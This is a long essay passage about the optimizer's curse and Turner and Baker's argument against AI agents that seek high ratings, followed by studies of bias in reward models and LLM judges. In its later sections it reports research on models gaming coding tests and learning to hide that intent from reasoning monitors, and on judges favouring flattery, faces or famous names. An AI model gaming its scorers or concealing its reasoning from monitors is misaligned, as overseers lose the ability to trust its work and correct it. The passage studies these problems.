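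The reassuring half of the result also requires the errors to be independent of true value. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, applied here to the mother, she judges excellent and terrible plans perfectly, but her errors have a standard deviation of 2 on middling plans, whose true values lie between −1 and 1. Her rating is unbiased for every kind of plan, and the errors have light tails. But only about one plan in a billion is really worth as much as 6, and middling plans that she overrates that highly are far more common, so they fill the top of any long list. Kwa and colleagues say that the winner's expected true value approaches 0 as the list grows. The calculation seems to give 1 instead, because a plan worth 1 needs a slightly smaller error to reach a given rating. Either way, she eventually gains nothing by considering more plans.

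Kwa and colleagues were writing about the training of language models, where a program called a reward model scores the language model's answers. Scores from the two reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed too. But other researchers had found that pushing such scores too high made the answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors and true value are not independent.

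This kind of dependence arises easily when a search can create plans as well as choose among existing ones. Say the boy has ten free hours a week. An hour of homework adds 1 point to both a plan's true value and the mother's rating of it, while an hour near the gym teacher adds 1.5 points to the rating and nothing to the true value. The mother starts with ten hours of homework and changes the plan one hour at a time, keeping any change that raises her rating. Each hour she moves from homework to the gym raises the rating by 0.5 and lowers the true value by 1. After ten changes, the rating has risen from 10 to 15 and the true value has fallen from 10 to 0.

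She never compared a long list of plans, and she only ever wanted a good one. But every change she tried gave her a chance to increase *U*, and each hour at the gym replaced an hour of homework. If she had chosen from existing clubs, she could have had no more of the teacher's time than the fullest timetable offered.

Capping the scale would not solve this. Her ratings can't go above 20, so they can't strictly have a heavy tail, but once several plans reach 20, the scale no longer distinguishes a good plan from one full of gym visits.

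### Shrinking the ratings

Smith and Winkler recommend treating each rating as evidence about a plan's value and combining it with what the chooser already believed, an approach they call "disciplined skepticism". Before looking at the ratings, the chooser writes down a prior (a probability distribution for the plans' true values) and an estimate of how accurate her ratings are. She then uses Bayes' rule to calculate each plan's expected true value given its rating, and chooses the plan with the highest.

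In the worked model, true value accounts for four-fifths of the variance in the ratings, so a plan's expected true value is 0.8 times its rating, with both measured from the average plan. The top-rated of a hundred plans has a rating of 2.80 on average. Multiplying by 0.8 shrinks this to 2.24, which is exactly that plan's expected true value. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) shows why this works whichever plan the evaluator picks. The shrunken figure is by definition the average true value given the ratings she has seen, so choosing on the basis of those ratings cannot make it too high.

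This correction removes the disappointment but doesn't help her choose, because multiplying each rating's distance from the average by 0.8 leaves the ratings in the same order. Suppose she rates the library at 16 and the club at 17, and expects an average plan to be worth 14. The library's rating becomes 14 + 0.8 × 2 = 15.6 and the club's becomes 14 + 0.8 × 3 = 16.4. She still sends her son to the club, even though the library is the better plan.

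Shrinkage can change the choice when some ratings are more accurate than others, because it lowers the unreliable ones more. A reader's comment on the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is marked 50, and its label is exact. Each of the other nine labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The highest of these is 60, so anyone who goes by the labels takes that box, but all nine contain 45 coins. Someone who allowed for the large errors, and for having picked the highest of nine, would have taken the box marked 50. The mother is in a similar position if she has visited the library many times and knows the clubs only from their brochures.

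In the worked model, she can improve her choice only if she knows how much of the teacher each plan contains. If she can measure *U* and knows *b*, she can subtract *bU* from every rating, which leaves *V*. The winner among a hundred plans is then worth 2.51 instead of 2.24, and its corrected rating is an accurate forecast of its value.

The mother doesn't have to get *b* exactly right. If she subtracts *cU* instead, what remains is *V* + (*b* − *c*)*U*, and the ranking improves as long as *c* is more than zero and less than twice *b*. If *c* is exactly twice *b*, the ranking is as distorted as before, but it now favours plans that involve the teacher less. Correcting the forecast is harder, because unless *c* equals *b*, she still has to shrink it to allow for the remaining distortion.

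The mother could correct the forecast without a prior. One way is to choose by her own ratings and then ask somebody else to rate the winning plan. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that the new rating will be right on average if it is unbiased and its errors are independent of hers, which rules out another parent with a crush on the same man. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2021), in *Inference on Winners*, developed estimates that account for how an option was selected and are too high as often as they are too low. Like shrinkage by a constant factor, these methods improve her forecast for the plan she has picked but don't lead her to pick a better one.

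### A wrong prior and a long list

Ben-Haim questions where the probabilities in the Bayesian remedy are supposed to come from. A mother who overestimates how much plans differ in true value will shrink their ratings too little. If she takes the standard deviation of true value to be 2 when it is really 1, she multiplies each rating by 0.94 instead of 0.8, and forecasts 2.64 for a winner worth 2.24. Smith and Winkler suggest estimating parts of the prior from the ratings themselves, so that each shrinks partly towards the average rating, but this too requires assumptions about how true values and errors vary.

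That kind of error applies to every plan equally, so it affects only the forecast. An error that applies only to some plans is more serious, because a long search is likely to find those plans. *Goodhart's Curse*, a LessWrong article, argues that a search over a very wide space of possibilities would "seek out and blow up any flaws in the prior". Turner and Baker (2022) quote the argument in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, the essay that the mother and the gym teacher come from.

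Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the mother's prior, with *b* at 0.5, is right for 99 plans in 100. The other plan in each hundred puts the boy in the teacher's company in a way that affects the mother much more strongly, so *b* is 3. She should multiply the ratings of those plans by 0.1, but she doesn't know that they are different and multiplies by 0.8.

With a list of ten plans, there is a 90 percent chance that none is of this kind, and her prior works well. A list of a thousand contains about ten such plans. The highest-rated of these gets 4.9 on average, while the highest-rated of the 990 ordinary plans gets 3.6. About three times in four, one of these ten has the highest rating on the whole list. If its rating is 4.9, she shrinks that to 3.9 and thinks she has been careful, but its expected true value is only 0.5.

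Her prior was right about 99 percent of the plans, and her mistake about the rest mattered only because she looked at so many. To correct for it, she would need to know which plans affect her unusually strongly, not just that a few of them do.

Turner and Baker conclude that, as far as they know, nobody can avoid the optimizer's curse in every case. The example supports the narrower claim that a prior which is safe for ten options may be unsafe for a thousand. If the mother's prior had allowed for an occasional very large *b*, she would have grown more suspicious as the ratings rose, and would have preferred an ordinary plan rated 3.6 to a strange one rated 4.9.

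### Disappointment and bad choices

Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is over-optimism and does not mean that the optimizer chooses badly. He describes a person who repeatedly chooses between two options, always picking the one with the higher estimated payoff, and then uses those estimates to predict the total payoff. Each choice may be the best she could make with the information she had, but her prediction will be too high. Similarly, a mother who chooses a club every term and adds up the winning ratings will overestimate how good the year will be.

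When three options have equal value, the chooser is disappointed by 0.85 on average but loses nothing, because no other choice would have been better. In the model with the crush, the highest-rated plan is also the best bet for someone who has only the ratings, but the mother could have had better ratings. With a hundred plans, she overestimates the winner by 0.56 and gets a plan worth roughly a quarter of a unit less than the one she would have chosen without a crush. Gelman's point is right about unbiased estimates that use all the available information, but an unendorsed factor is a reason to think that the estimates could have been better.

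A person can also choose badly without being disappointed. Turner and Baker describe a researcher choosing which of three projects to work on next month, who happens to be grumpy while he considers the second. He may pass it over, even though it would have seemed the most promising on more careful reflection. Suppose the projects deserve ratings of 6, 8 and 7, and his mood lowers his rating of the second by 2 points. He rates them 6, 6 and 7, picks the third, and finds that it is worth exactly the 7 he expected, so he has no reason to suspect that he passed up a better project.

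Turner and Baker use the example to argue that the curse varies in severity and is usually mild in everyday decisions. The earlier comparison of plans A and B supports this, since the worse plan could win only if corruption outweighed the difference in value. For the same reason, the researcher can lose at most 2 points, however the projects compare. In general, the loss from corruption cannot exceed the difference in error between the most inflated and the most deflated ratings on the list.

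That gap is small when the list is short and the errors are small. In the worked model, with *b* at 0.5, it averages 0.85 for three plans and 2.5 for a hundred, and the average loss is about a tenth of the gap. The limit gives much less protection when someone searches through millions of plans or can build a plan around whatever inflates the rating most.

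## Aiming at a good rating or at the thing rated

The boy in the parable, whom Turner and Baker call evaluation-child, builds his plans around whatever his mother will rate most highly. In the other version, the mother makes her son, value-child, care about hard work and good behaviour themselves. She has the same crush on the gym teacher in both versions, but only evaluation-child has a reason to exploit it.

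### Two boys grow up

At first the boys are hard to tell apart. Evaluation-child has a crude model of his mother and few ideas, so the plan she would rate highest is usually honest study. In the following invented example, both boys think of one new plan each year, evaluation-child predicts his mother's ratings correctly, and value-child judges the plans correctly.

| Year | New plan | True total | Mother's rating | Evaluation-child picks | Value-child picks |
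|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Library | 16 | 16 | Library | Library |
| 2 | Teacher's club | 15 | 17 | Club | Library |
| 3 | Teacher's assistant | 11 | 18 | Assistant | Library |
| 4 | Study group with a good tutor | 19 | 19 | Study group | Study group |
| 5 | A plan that exploits a flaw in her judgement | 0 | 20 | The exploit | Study group |

In the fourth year, evaluation-child seems to have reformed. He has no preference for bad plans, and he studies hard because studying now gets the best rating he can find. A mother who watched only what he did that year would see no difference between him and value-child.

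In Turner and Baker's own, stranger ending, evaluation-child gets cleverer and works out how his mother evaluates plans. He finds that some meaningless scribbles on a blackboard, combined with a tilt of the head, make his model of her return "10 million" instead of the usual 8 or 9. Later still, he could think of an argument so persuasive that the model returns the highest number it can. He never has to deceive his real mother or interfere with anything she does, because he chooses plans by the ratings his model of her returns.

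Value-child has no reason to look for such plans, since scribbling on a blackboard is not hard work. He also thinks about how his values might change as he grows up, and takes care to keep them. Turner and Baker accept that a vastly more intelligent value-child might still do something terrible, but they think it would have a different cause.

### The argument against rating-seekers

Turner calls evaluation-child's way of choosing "grader-optimization", meaning that the agent's main or only goal is a high rating. An agent can use ratings without being a grader-optimizer. For example, a man might think of five ways to spend the day with his brother and pick the one that sounds most fun. He would be a grader-optimizer if his only goal in life were to find the plan he would rate as most fun.

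The term also describes what an agent wants, not how it came to want it. For example, a teacher can use marks to train a pupil who ends up caring about chemistry rather than marks.

Written out, the argument has five steps.

1. Any evaluator that people know how to build will badly overrate some plans.
2. Some of these plans get higher ratings than any good plan does.
3. An agent that wants only a high rating will choose such a plan if it finds one.
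4. A more capable agent will find more of them.
5. An agent that holds the value itself has no reason to look for them.

Turner concludes that designers should try to make an AI system care about the thing they want rather than about their evaluation of it.

Turner and Baker point out that simple goals do not seem to make the evaluator's job easier than complicated ones like human values. They expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to find a plan that fools the evaluator even when the goal is planting flowers or playing noughts and crosses. They argue that even if a group of people spent 5,000 years thinking about each plan, a large enough set of plans would include one that impaired their thinking and got an enormous rating. Turner estimated a chance of about 95 percent that nobody will train an evaluator secure against an agent of similar ability, and about 90 percent even if the evaluator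 is somewhat cleverer than the agent. He gives no calculation for these estimates.

Turner and Baker argue that judging a plan stops being easier than inventing one when the inventor knows how the judge works and designs the plan to fool her. An evaluator therefore can't count on staying ahead of such an inventor. A marker can usually spot a bad essay, but she may miss one by a student who has studied her marking for years and wants only a good mark.

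Turner adds that an evaluator who sees one plan at a time may not use a consistent scale. He imagines scoring a plan to help at a soup kitchen. It seems good, but he doesn't know whether to give it 20 or 0.1, because he can't see what he would give all the other plans. A search through many plans will tend to find those he happened to score on a generous scale.

Turner grants some exceptions to the argument. If an evaluator gives 1 point to a single plan that she wrote out herself and 0 to every other, no plan can fool her. An agent with only a few simple actions to choose from also has little room to exploit her errors. The argument does apply to agents that people would use to find good plans they could not have thought of themselves, which is where such an agent would be most useful.

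Turner and Baker also object that the design is wasteful. They quote a principle that engineers should not build a system that tries to hurt them and then add safeguards, just as nobody would design a toaster with a small refrigerator inside it. In grader-optimization, one part of the system works to find plans that fool the evaluator, while the evaluator works to avoid being fooled.

### How an agent might avoid fooling itself

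Value-child has to judge plans too, and he can make mistakes. If he considered enough plans, the optimizer's curse would apply to his choices as it does to his mother's. Turner answers that value-child would foresee this and search differently.

He bases this on shard theory, his account of values. A shard is an influence on a person's decisions that past rewards have built up and that operates in certain situations. Someone who values sweets may have thousands of small dispositions, such as reaching for a sweet when they see one or planning a trip to the shop when they are hungry. They would still like sweets if they lost a few of these. On this account, a person's values guide their search for plans. No part of the person scores every possible plan, so they cannot search for the one with the highest score.

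Turner illustrates this with value-child's first morning at school. His friends are talking about a video game. He predicts that if he stays, he will still be thinking about the game in his maths class and will learn less. So he asks one of them about a homework problem and starts to walk away before the conversation can weaken his concentration.

In an adult example, a man is kind and considerate except when he enters one particular holiday home with his wife, where he becomes angry and abusive. If he knows this and does not start out in the house, he will stay away from it and try to get rid of the "unendorsed value". He does not need to be good in every possible situation, because he has some control over which situations he enters.

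Turner applies the same idea to thinking. Considering a plan is an action with consequences, so an agent can judge whether to consider it. Suppose the mother knows about her crush, and the gym teacher offers to explain his club to her over dinner. She predicts that dinner would lead her to rate the club 20 and choose a worse plan for her son, so she declines and asks for the timetable by post. She can judge the dinner separately from the club, and decline before her rating of the club gets inflated.

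To show how this might work in a machine, Turner wrote a short sketch of a program for an agent that values diamonds. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing and scores it by how many diamonds it predicts will result. It then generates five possible changes to the plan and keeps each one that raises the predicted number of diamonds. The comments in the code suggest that this should continue until no change helps, but the code as written acts after every five. A plan can include searching for further plans in some other way, and the agent scores that search too by the diamonds it expects to result. If it predicts that a certain kind of search would end with it fooling itself, it expects few diamonds from that search and does something else.

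Turner says the sketch leaves a lot out. One omission is serious. The loop works the same way as the mother's hour-by-hour changes to her son's week, which left him with no homework even though she wanted a good plan throughout. She would have stopped only if she had predicted that revising the plan by her own ratings would lead her astray, but in the parable she does not know about the crush.

So reflection protects an agent from the flaws that it knows about or can suspect. For example, an agent could notice that very unusual plans with very high ratings tend to disappoint, and avoid them without knowing why. Value-child can correct for any flaw he discovers, whereas evaluation-child would exploit it to get a better rating. But Turner's claim that a reflective agent automatically avoids the worst of the optimizer's curse assumes much self-knowledge, and people's denials about what has influenced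 them suggest that such knowledge may be hard to gain.

### The boy who takes ever harder courses

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that rating-seekers are dangerous when their evaluators have exploitable errors. But he objected that Turner compared a realistic evaluation-child with an ideal value-child. The mother has to instil the value in her son, and she may get it slightly wrong. Shah imagines an "almost-value-child" who values doing challenging things that require hard work. This child enrols in harder and harder courses, and his grades get worse and worse. He sincerely holds the value he was given and hasn't fooled anyone, but his mother wanted something else.

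Turner replied that values do not have to be perfect. One person who cares about school may lean towards good grades and another towards learning, and both will probably do well. Two people obsessed with diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white, would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent. By contrast, Turner argues, a tiny flaw in an evaluator can be disastrous even if it affects only one plan, provided the agent finds that plan.

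Shah accepted that weakening or removing part of a value might do little harm, but he worried about a value that pointed at the wrong thing. A trainer who wants an AI system to make diamonds might mistakenly reward it for producing pictures of diamonds, and so teach it to value pictures. Or the system might learn to value pretty, transparent rocks, which would make no difference until it grew powerful enough to cover the universe in quartz. Turner's examples of harmless imperfection do not answer this worry, because the people in them all care about roughly the right thing.

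Value-child is determined to keep his values, which makes matters worse if they are wrong. Suppose the mother decides after a year that her son should work less and see more of his friends. Evaluation-child would change at once, because her ratings have changed. Almost-value-child would see her change of mind as a threat to what he cares about. Shah raised a related advantage of rating-seekers, which is that the evaluator need not know in advance what she wants. She can give the highest rating to a plan that helps her find out.

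He also thought that Turner demanded too much of evaluators. Let *S* be the set of plans that an agent is able to find, and *R* the rating as before. A rating-seeker will choose a good plan as long as

highest *R* among the good plans in *S* > highest *R* among the bad plans in *S*.

In the fourth year of the earlier example, the study group's rating of 19 beats the assistant's 18, so the condition holds. In the fifth year the boy discovers a bad plan with a rating of 20, and the condition fails. The mother's opinion of plans he will never think of doesn't matter. Shah argued that an evaluator has to be robust enough for the agent it evaluates, but doesn't have to be perfect.

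Turner answers that *S* grows as the agent becomes more capable, but the evaluator can improve too. Shah describes an evaluator that sees the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself, and that rejects any plan that would make the agent much cleverer without improving the evaluator to match. Whether an evaluator can keep up this way is an empirical question, and Turner's 90 percent is a guess about the answer.

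Charles Foster, who had commented on drafts of the essays, defended Turner by arguing that designers have more to get right with a rating-seeker. To get good results, they must make it want the ratings they had in mind and also build an evaluator that it cannot exploit. With a value-holder, they only have to instil the right value. Shah agreed that this would normally be a good reason to prefer the value-holder, but he thought both difficulties came from a single problem, accurately judging what an AI system is doing. Somebody who could do this well enough to instil the right value could probably use the same method to build a reliable evaluator.

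Suppose, for illustration, that designers have a 50 percent chance of getting an agent to want what they intended, whether that is a rating or the thing itself, and a 50 percent chance of building a sound evaluator. If the two are independent, the rating-seeker, which needs both, succeeds 25 percent of the time and the value-holder 50 percent. If success at one always brings success at the other, both agents succeed 50 percent of the time, and Foster's extra requirement makes no difference to the result.

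Foster and Shah ended with fairly similar views. Foster said value-holders were not obviously the better choice but still seemed more promising to him, partly because a rating-seeker held in check by a good evaluator would still want to escape the check. Shah said that if he had to choose between the two designs for work in which people don't yet know what they want, he would currently choose the rating-seeker.

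### Whether people already optimize an evaluator

Steven Byrnes, another researcher who commented on the essays, doubted that human planning was as different from grader-optimization as Turner suggested. People find each idea they consider more or less appealing, and they tend to do what appeals to them most. This feeling works much like an evaluator. If grader-optimization meant only this, everybody would be doing it, since it is almost a tautology that people do what they feel motivated to do.

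Byrnes thought Turner had conflated this with something much less common. A hedonist thinks about the feeling and looks for whatever will produce more of it. Most people think about their children or their work, and the feeling affects what they choose without being their goal. The mother might choose the club because it appeals to her, but she is trying to help her son. If she searched through brochures for the one she would most enjoy reading, she would be much more like evaluation-child.

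After they talked, Turner attributed much of the disagreement to his own unclear writing. In December 2022, he added to the original essay the example of the man and his brother, which makes the distinction Byrnes wanted.

Byrnes also argued that the conflict between designer and machine remains even when the machine holds a value directly. The machine makes diamonds as it understands them, which may not be how the designer understands them. If it thinks of a clever way to make a great many, the designer may think it has found a loophole in the instructions. In one of the essays, Turner answers a similar objection from someone else by arguing that a difference in values need not involve exploiting anyone. A boy who likes mocha when his father likes latte isn't searching for drinks that his father will overrate.

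The distinction is harder to draw in a machine. Shah asked why the diamond program was not itself a grader-optimizer, since it keeps changing its plan to raise the number its diamond-scoring part produces. Turner first said that a grader-optimizer would have a different scoring part, which counted the diamond-scorer's output instead of diamonds. He later added that the two agents would also think of different plans, because different rewards had shaped them. An animal welfare campaigner and a businessman likewise come up with different ideas, as well as rating the same ideas differently, because each has spent years learning to think of ideas of a particular kind. An agent that had been rewarded for raising a score would readily think of studying the scorer, which an agent rewarded for making diamonds would be less likely to do.

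Shah found this plausible, but he pointed out that it makes safety depend on the agent's history of rewards, which the essays had mostly left out of the comparison. Turner admitted that he had no satisfactory general definition of a grader-optimizer and had relied on examples instead. The examples are clear enough at the extremes, but many agents probably fall in between, caring partly about a goal and partly about how well they seem to be achieving it.

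Another commenter thought that even a well-brought-up value-child would eventually become a maximizer. Suppose a pandemic closes his school and he moves to a tropical island to live with an indulgent grandmother. The habits that kept him working at school no longer apply, so he has to work out what they were for, adopt "working hard" as an explicit goal, and plan for it in an unfamiliar place. He can then pursue that goal to an extreme, like a kind person who sums up her values as a simple moral theory and follows it even to extreme conclusions. Someone replied that he would still need his existing values to choose the goal and stick to it, and that few people who adopt a sweeping theory abandon their other values. This seems true of most people, but nobody knows whether it would be true of a much more intelligent agent.

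### Loyalty to an ideal

It is odd to say that the mother could distrust her ratings if they are her only guide. Vivek Hebbar suggested making sense of this by supposing that an agent is loyal to an ideal standard, *U*, which its evaluator roughly approximates. When the evaluator considers the plan "search as widely as possible and do whatever you rate highest", it can infer that some plans must score far better with it than they would by *U*, so it gives the wide search a low rating. For the same reason, an evaluator would approve its own replacement if it judged the new one to be closer to *U*.

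The mother could apply this reasoning to her own ratings. She wants what is really best for her son, and she treats her impression of a club as evidence of what that is. If she learns that she is about to read a thousand brochures, all written by people who know about her crush, she can predict that her favourite will probably be a bad choice.

Turner liked the comment but did not think that an ideal was needed. In his view a person is made up of shards "all the way down", with no further standard behind them that she secretly follows. When she distrusts her judgement, some of her values are responding to a prediction about what the others would lead her to do. The man with the holiday home stays away because he loves his wife and can predict what will happen, and he does not have to compare his anger with an ideal version of himself.

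Another participant was tempted by Hebbar's proposal but could not say what his own ideal was. People had also been improving their judgement long before anyone described such a standard. They notice choices they regret, look for patterns in other people's mistakes, and talk things over. Another suggestion was that an agent might compare an evaluation it made beforehand with one it made afterwards. Someone who lets a friend persuade her that she will like coffee, and then finds it disgusting, has learned something about her foresight without consulting an ideal.

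Hebbar's ideal plays much the same role as the ideal advisor of Railton and Smith, and it has a similar weakness, since several candidates may fit that role. Turner's account doesn't require choosing one, but it makes it harder to say why a particular influence is the unendorsed one. The man's anger is a shard, just as his kindness is. While he is in the house, his anger may lead him to reject his kindness as firmly as he rejects his anger everywhere else. Turner can say that the kindness operates in far more situations and guides most of the man's planning, but this only tells us which influence will probably prevail. Watson made the same objection to Frankfurt, arguing that adding more desires does not explain why one of them represents the person.

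As with the ideal advisor, the disagreement matters less when the thing rated is a matter of fact. The mother can check her ratings against the hours her son worked, but an agent that has to judge what would be good for people has no such record.

### What trained models do about their scorers

Turner expected that training would rarely produce a grader-optimizer. He agreed with Shah that systems trained under careful human oversight would probably end up with direct goals, even though their trainers used ratings throughout. Since 2022 developers have trained language models extensively on tasks that a program can score, such as writing code that must pass tests, so models can learn about the scorers as well as about code.

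Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they act. In coding tasks, the models sometimes wrote that they would get the tests to pass without solving the problem. A second model that read this reasoning caught far more of the cheating than one that saw only the actions. When the researchers penalised such statements in training, the model cheated less at first. With more of this training, it learned to leave its intentions out of the written reasoning and kept cheating.

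These models could represent the scorer, plan around it, and adapt when part of the scoring changed. We would expect this from the argument against rating-seekers, and it gives us less reason to hope that training on scores will reliably produce agents that think only about the task. But it does not show that a high score was the models' main goal. A model may have picked up a habit of taking shortcuts because they had led to rewards, just as a pupil can learn exam tricks without caring much about exams.

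A version of the counterfactual test could help distinguish a habit of this kind from a desire for high scores. Researchers would keep the task the same and change what the model believes about the scorer, for example by telling it that nobody will score this attempt, or that a different program will. A grader-optimizer should change its plan in response, while a model with a fixed habit would be more likely to take the same shortcut regardless. The result would be easiest to interpret if the model had no reason to suspect a test.

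Turner has clarified his view since 2022 more than he has changed it. His website still describes grader-optimization as doomed and includes the December 2022 note about what the term means. His later work has looked at how models come to reason about their scorers. For *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Turner had a model answer problems under instructions that encouraged it to game the tests. They discarded every answer that did so and trained the model on the honest ones, with the instructions removed. The model still gamed the tests more often afterwards. The reasoning behind the honest answers had contained more discussion of gaming the tests than usual, and the model seems to have learned from that as well.

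The result fits Turner's view that it matters why an agent chooses a plan, not just which plan it chooses. It also supports Shah, because the trainers rewarded only good behaviour and still produced a model with the wrong tendencies. Similarly, a mother who praised her son only when he worked hard might not get value-child.

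## Irrelevant features in AI reward models and judges

Developers can't have people read every answer that a language model produces in training, so they often train a second program, a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. The language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers also use language models as judges, for example to compare two chatbots or screen job applicants. These programs are easier to test than the mother, because they can rate two versions of the same plan without remembering the first.

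### How a program learns to rate

To collect training data, developers show people a question with two answers and record which answer they pick. The reward model gives each answer a score, *R*. The standard formula, which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) set out in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

*P*(A preferred to B) = σ(*R*(A) − *R*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

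The probability that a person chooses one option over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 point gives 73 percent, and a lead of 2 points gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

Preference data record which answer people chose but not why. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one answer used a list, people chose it 65.5 percent of the time. A reward model whose only input was whether each answer used a list would fit those choices best by giving lists an extra ln(0.655 / 0.345) = 0.64 points. The bonus would be the same whether people liked lists or better-informed writers just happened to use them. When only one answer contained jargon, people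 chose it 54.4 percent of the time, which would give jargon a bonus of 0.18 points by the same calculation.

A judge is a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers or to score a single answer, so it needs no training comparisons of its own. It applies whatever associations it picked up in training, including any that came from an earlier reward model.

### Where the irrelevant features come from

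Some irrelevant features come from the raters. A rater in a hurry may pick the answer that looks more thorough and admit, when asked, that she didn't check it. A reward model that predicts her choices accurately will also favour answers that look thorough, just as the boy's model of his mother included the effect of her crush.

Other irrelevant features gain their influence during training. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of these. On average, the presence of a feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with a reward model's (+0.36). The model probably learned to favour these features because long or technical answers in ordinary training data are often better in other ways, and length is easier to detect than accuracy. More careful raters would make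 fewer of the mistakes that hurried people make, but they might not fix this problem, because the answers they rightly preferred could still tend to be longer.

Work on these biases has not removed them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five strong reward models and found that length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) still affected the scores. It also found effects from the order of answers and the styles of particular language models.

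Judges have similar problems. *BiasScope* (2026), which describes a system for detecting biases in judges, starts from a list of known biases. A judge may favour whichever answer comes first or last, or change its standards when told that experts have polished a text. Position bias is the easiest to test for, since the tester only has to swap the answers and ask again.

A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) lists favouritism towards a model's own family among documented biases. The judge could be responding to style or to the author's name, so *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) kept the text fixed and changed the label. When the label named a rival model, Claude rated a text about chess 0.77 points higher, while Gemini rated a text about economics 0.28 points lower, so the results did not show a consistent preference for the judge's own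 family. These figures come from an earlier round with only four texts, too few to be reliable according to the paper. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the label on a research proposal moved its scores for novelty and excitement in one direction and its score for feasibility in the other, an effect that checking only the total could miss.

### Comparing rewritten answers

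Bharadwaj and colleagues measured each feature's effect with a version of the counterfactual test. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to add that feature. In one example, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

The researchers had a model rewrite each answer to add jargon, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than comparing the original with the first rewrite, because the model also makes other changes when it rewrites text, and the effect of those changes could have been mistaken for the effect of jargon. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority's choice served as the standard.

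For each feature, the researchers measured skew, which is how often a model prefers the version with the feature, and miscalibration, which is how often its choice differs from the human majority's. A model can have the same skew as people and still be badly miscalibrated. If people and the model each preferred the flattering answer in half the pairs, but in opposite halves, their skews would match even though they disagreed on every pair.

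The four reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4 percent of pairs on average, and in more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. The study also tested the commercial models Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. They preferred the flattering answer roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. The reward models favoured flattery no more than people did, so a developer cannot assume that a judge and a reward model share the same faults.

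Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because replacing one of three people can easily change the majority. A bigger limitation is that the reward models are measured against people's preferences. The models did best on lists, which they favoured about as often as people did. If people liked the lists only because they looked organised, the models would have copied an unendorsed factor and still scored well. To check, the researchers would have to ask people whether they stood by their choices, or measure something else, such as how much they had understood.

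### Faces, photographs and famous backers

*Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) reports a close counterpart to the gym teacher case. GPT-4o chose which startup to fund after seeing only the founders' faces, which were computer-generated and which earlier researchers had altered to look more or less competent. Across 30 pairs, shown in varying order, it tended to back the person whose face people would judge more competent. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern, usually more strongly. Lehr and colleagues note that such impressions have little or no basis in reality.

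The models had no business plan to read, so this is closer to the weak form of the halo effect, in which an evaluator guesses what she can't see. The models could have refused to choose or picked at random, but the experiment does not show that a face would outweigh a good plan. It also varied apparent competence rather than attractiveness.

Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) varied attractiveness itself in *Beauty and the Bias*. They took photographs of 462 people and made a second version of each with a beauty filter. Human raters had found 96.1 percent of the faces more attractive with the filter and none less attractive. The researchers then asked seven openly available models questions such as whether the person was confident or insecure. They asked each question in four orders and averaged the answers to cancel out any bias towards the first option.

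For 33 questions that set a good trait against a bad one, the filter made a statistically significant difference in an average of 92.6 percent of cases (from the paper's results table; the abstract gives 94.8 percent). Nearly all of these differences favoured the filtered face. The percentages measure how often the researchers detected an effect, not how large it was, and with hundreds of faces even a small effect can be significant. The models also had no information about each person except a face.

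In *Blinded by Context* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2025), models read a job description and a résumé, then answered ten questions about the applicant's competence. They repeated this with pictures showing the applicant's face unchanged in different settings. Compared with the résumé alone, a picture in an office raised GPT-4o's total by 1.9 points, while one of the applicant cooking lowered it by 0.2. One version of another model, LLaVA-OneVision, added 5.7 points for a picture on a rooftop. It also added more than 3 points for every other setting, so it may have been responding mostly to the presence of a picture. The larger version of a third model, InternVL2.5, gave slightly lower totals with every picture.

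*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested whether a famous backer changes an LLM's assessment of a business model. It added one sentence to the instructions, saying that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person backed the business. The famous names shifted the assessment by 12 to 13 percentage points. An experienced investor's support might be evidence that a business will succeed, so the shift is a distortion only if the LLM was asked to assess just the business model as described.

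Newer models can respond to even weaker associations. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash gave applicants with sparse files an average score of 1.08. Giving an applicant a public figure's exact name raised this by 26 percent, or about 0.28 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave almost everyone a 5, so the name made no difference, but the scores were also useless for choosing between applicants.

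Not every test finds an effect. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) had two models review research papers with the authors' identities hidden, prestigious or obscure. One model's average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38, and the other's varied just as little. But in *Justice in Judgment* (2025), AI reviewers favoured authors from high-status institutions, and finer-grained scores showed preferences even when the final ratings looked neutral. The studies tested different systems, so they could both be right, but similar final scores are only weak evidence that the authors' identities had no influence.

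### The flattering update to GPT-4o

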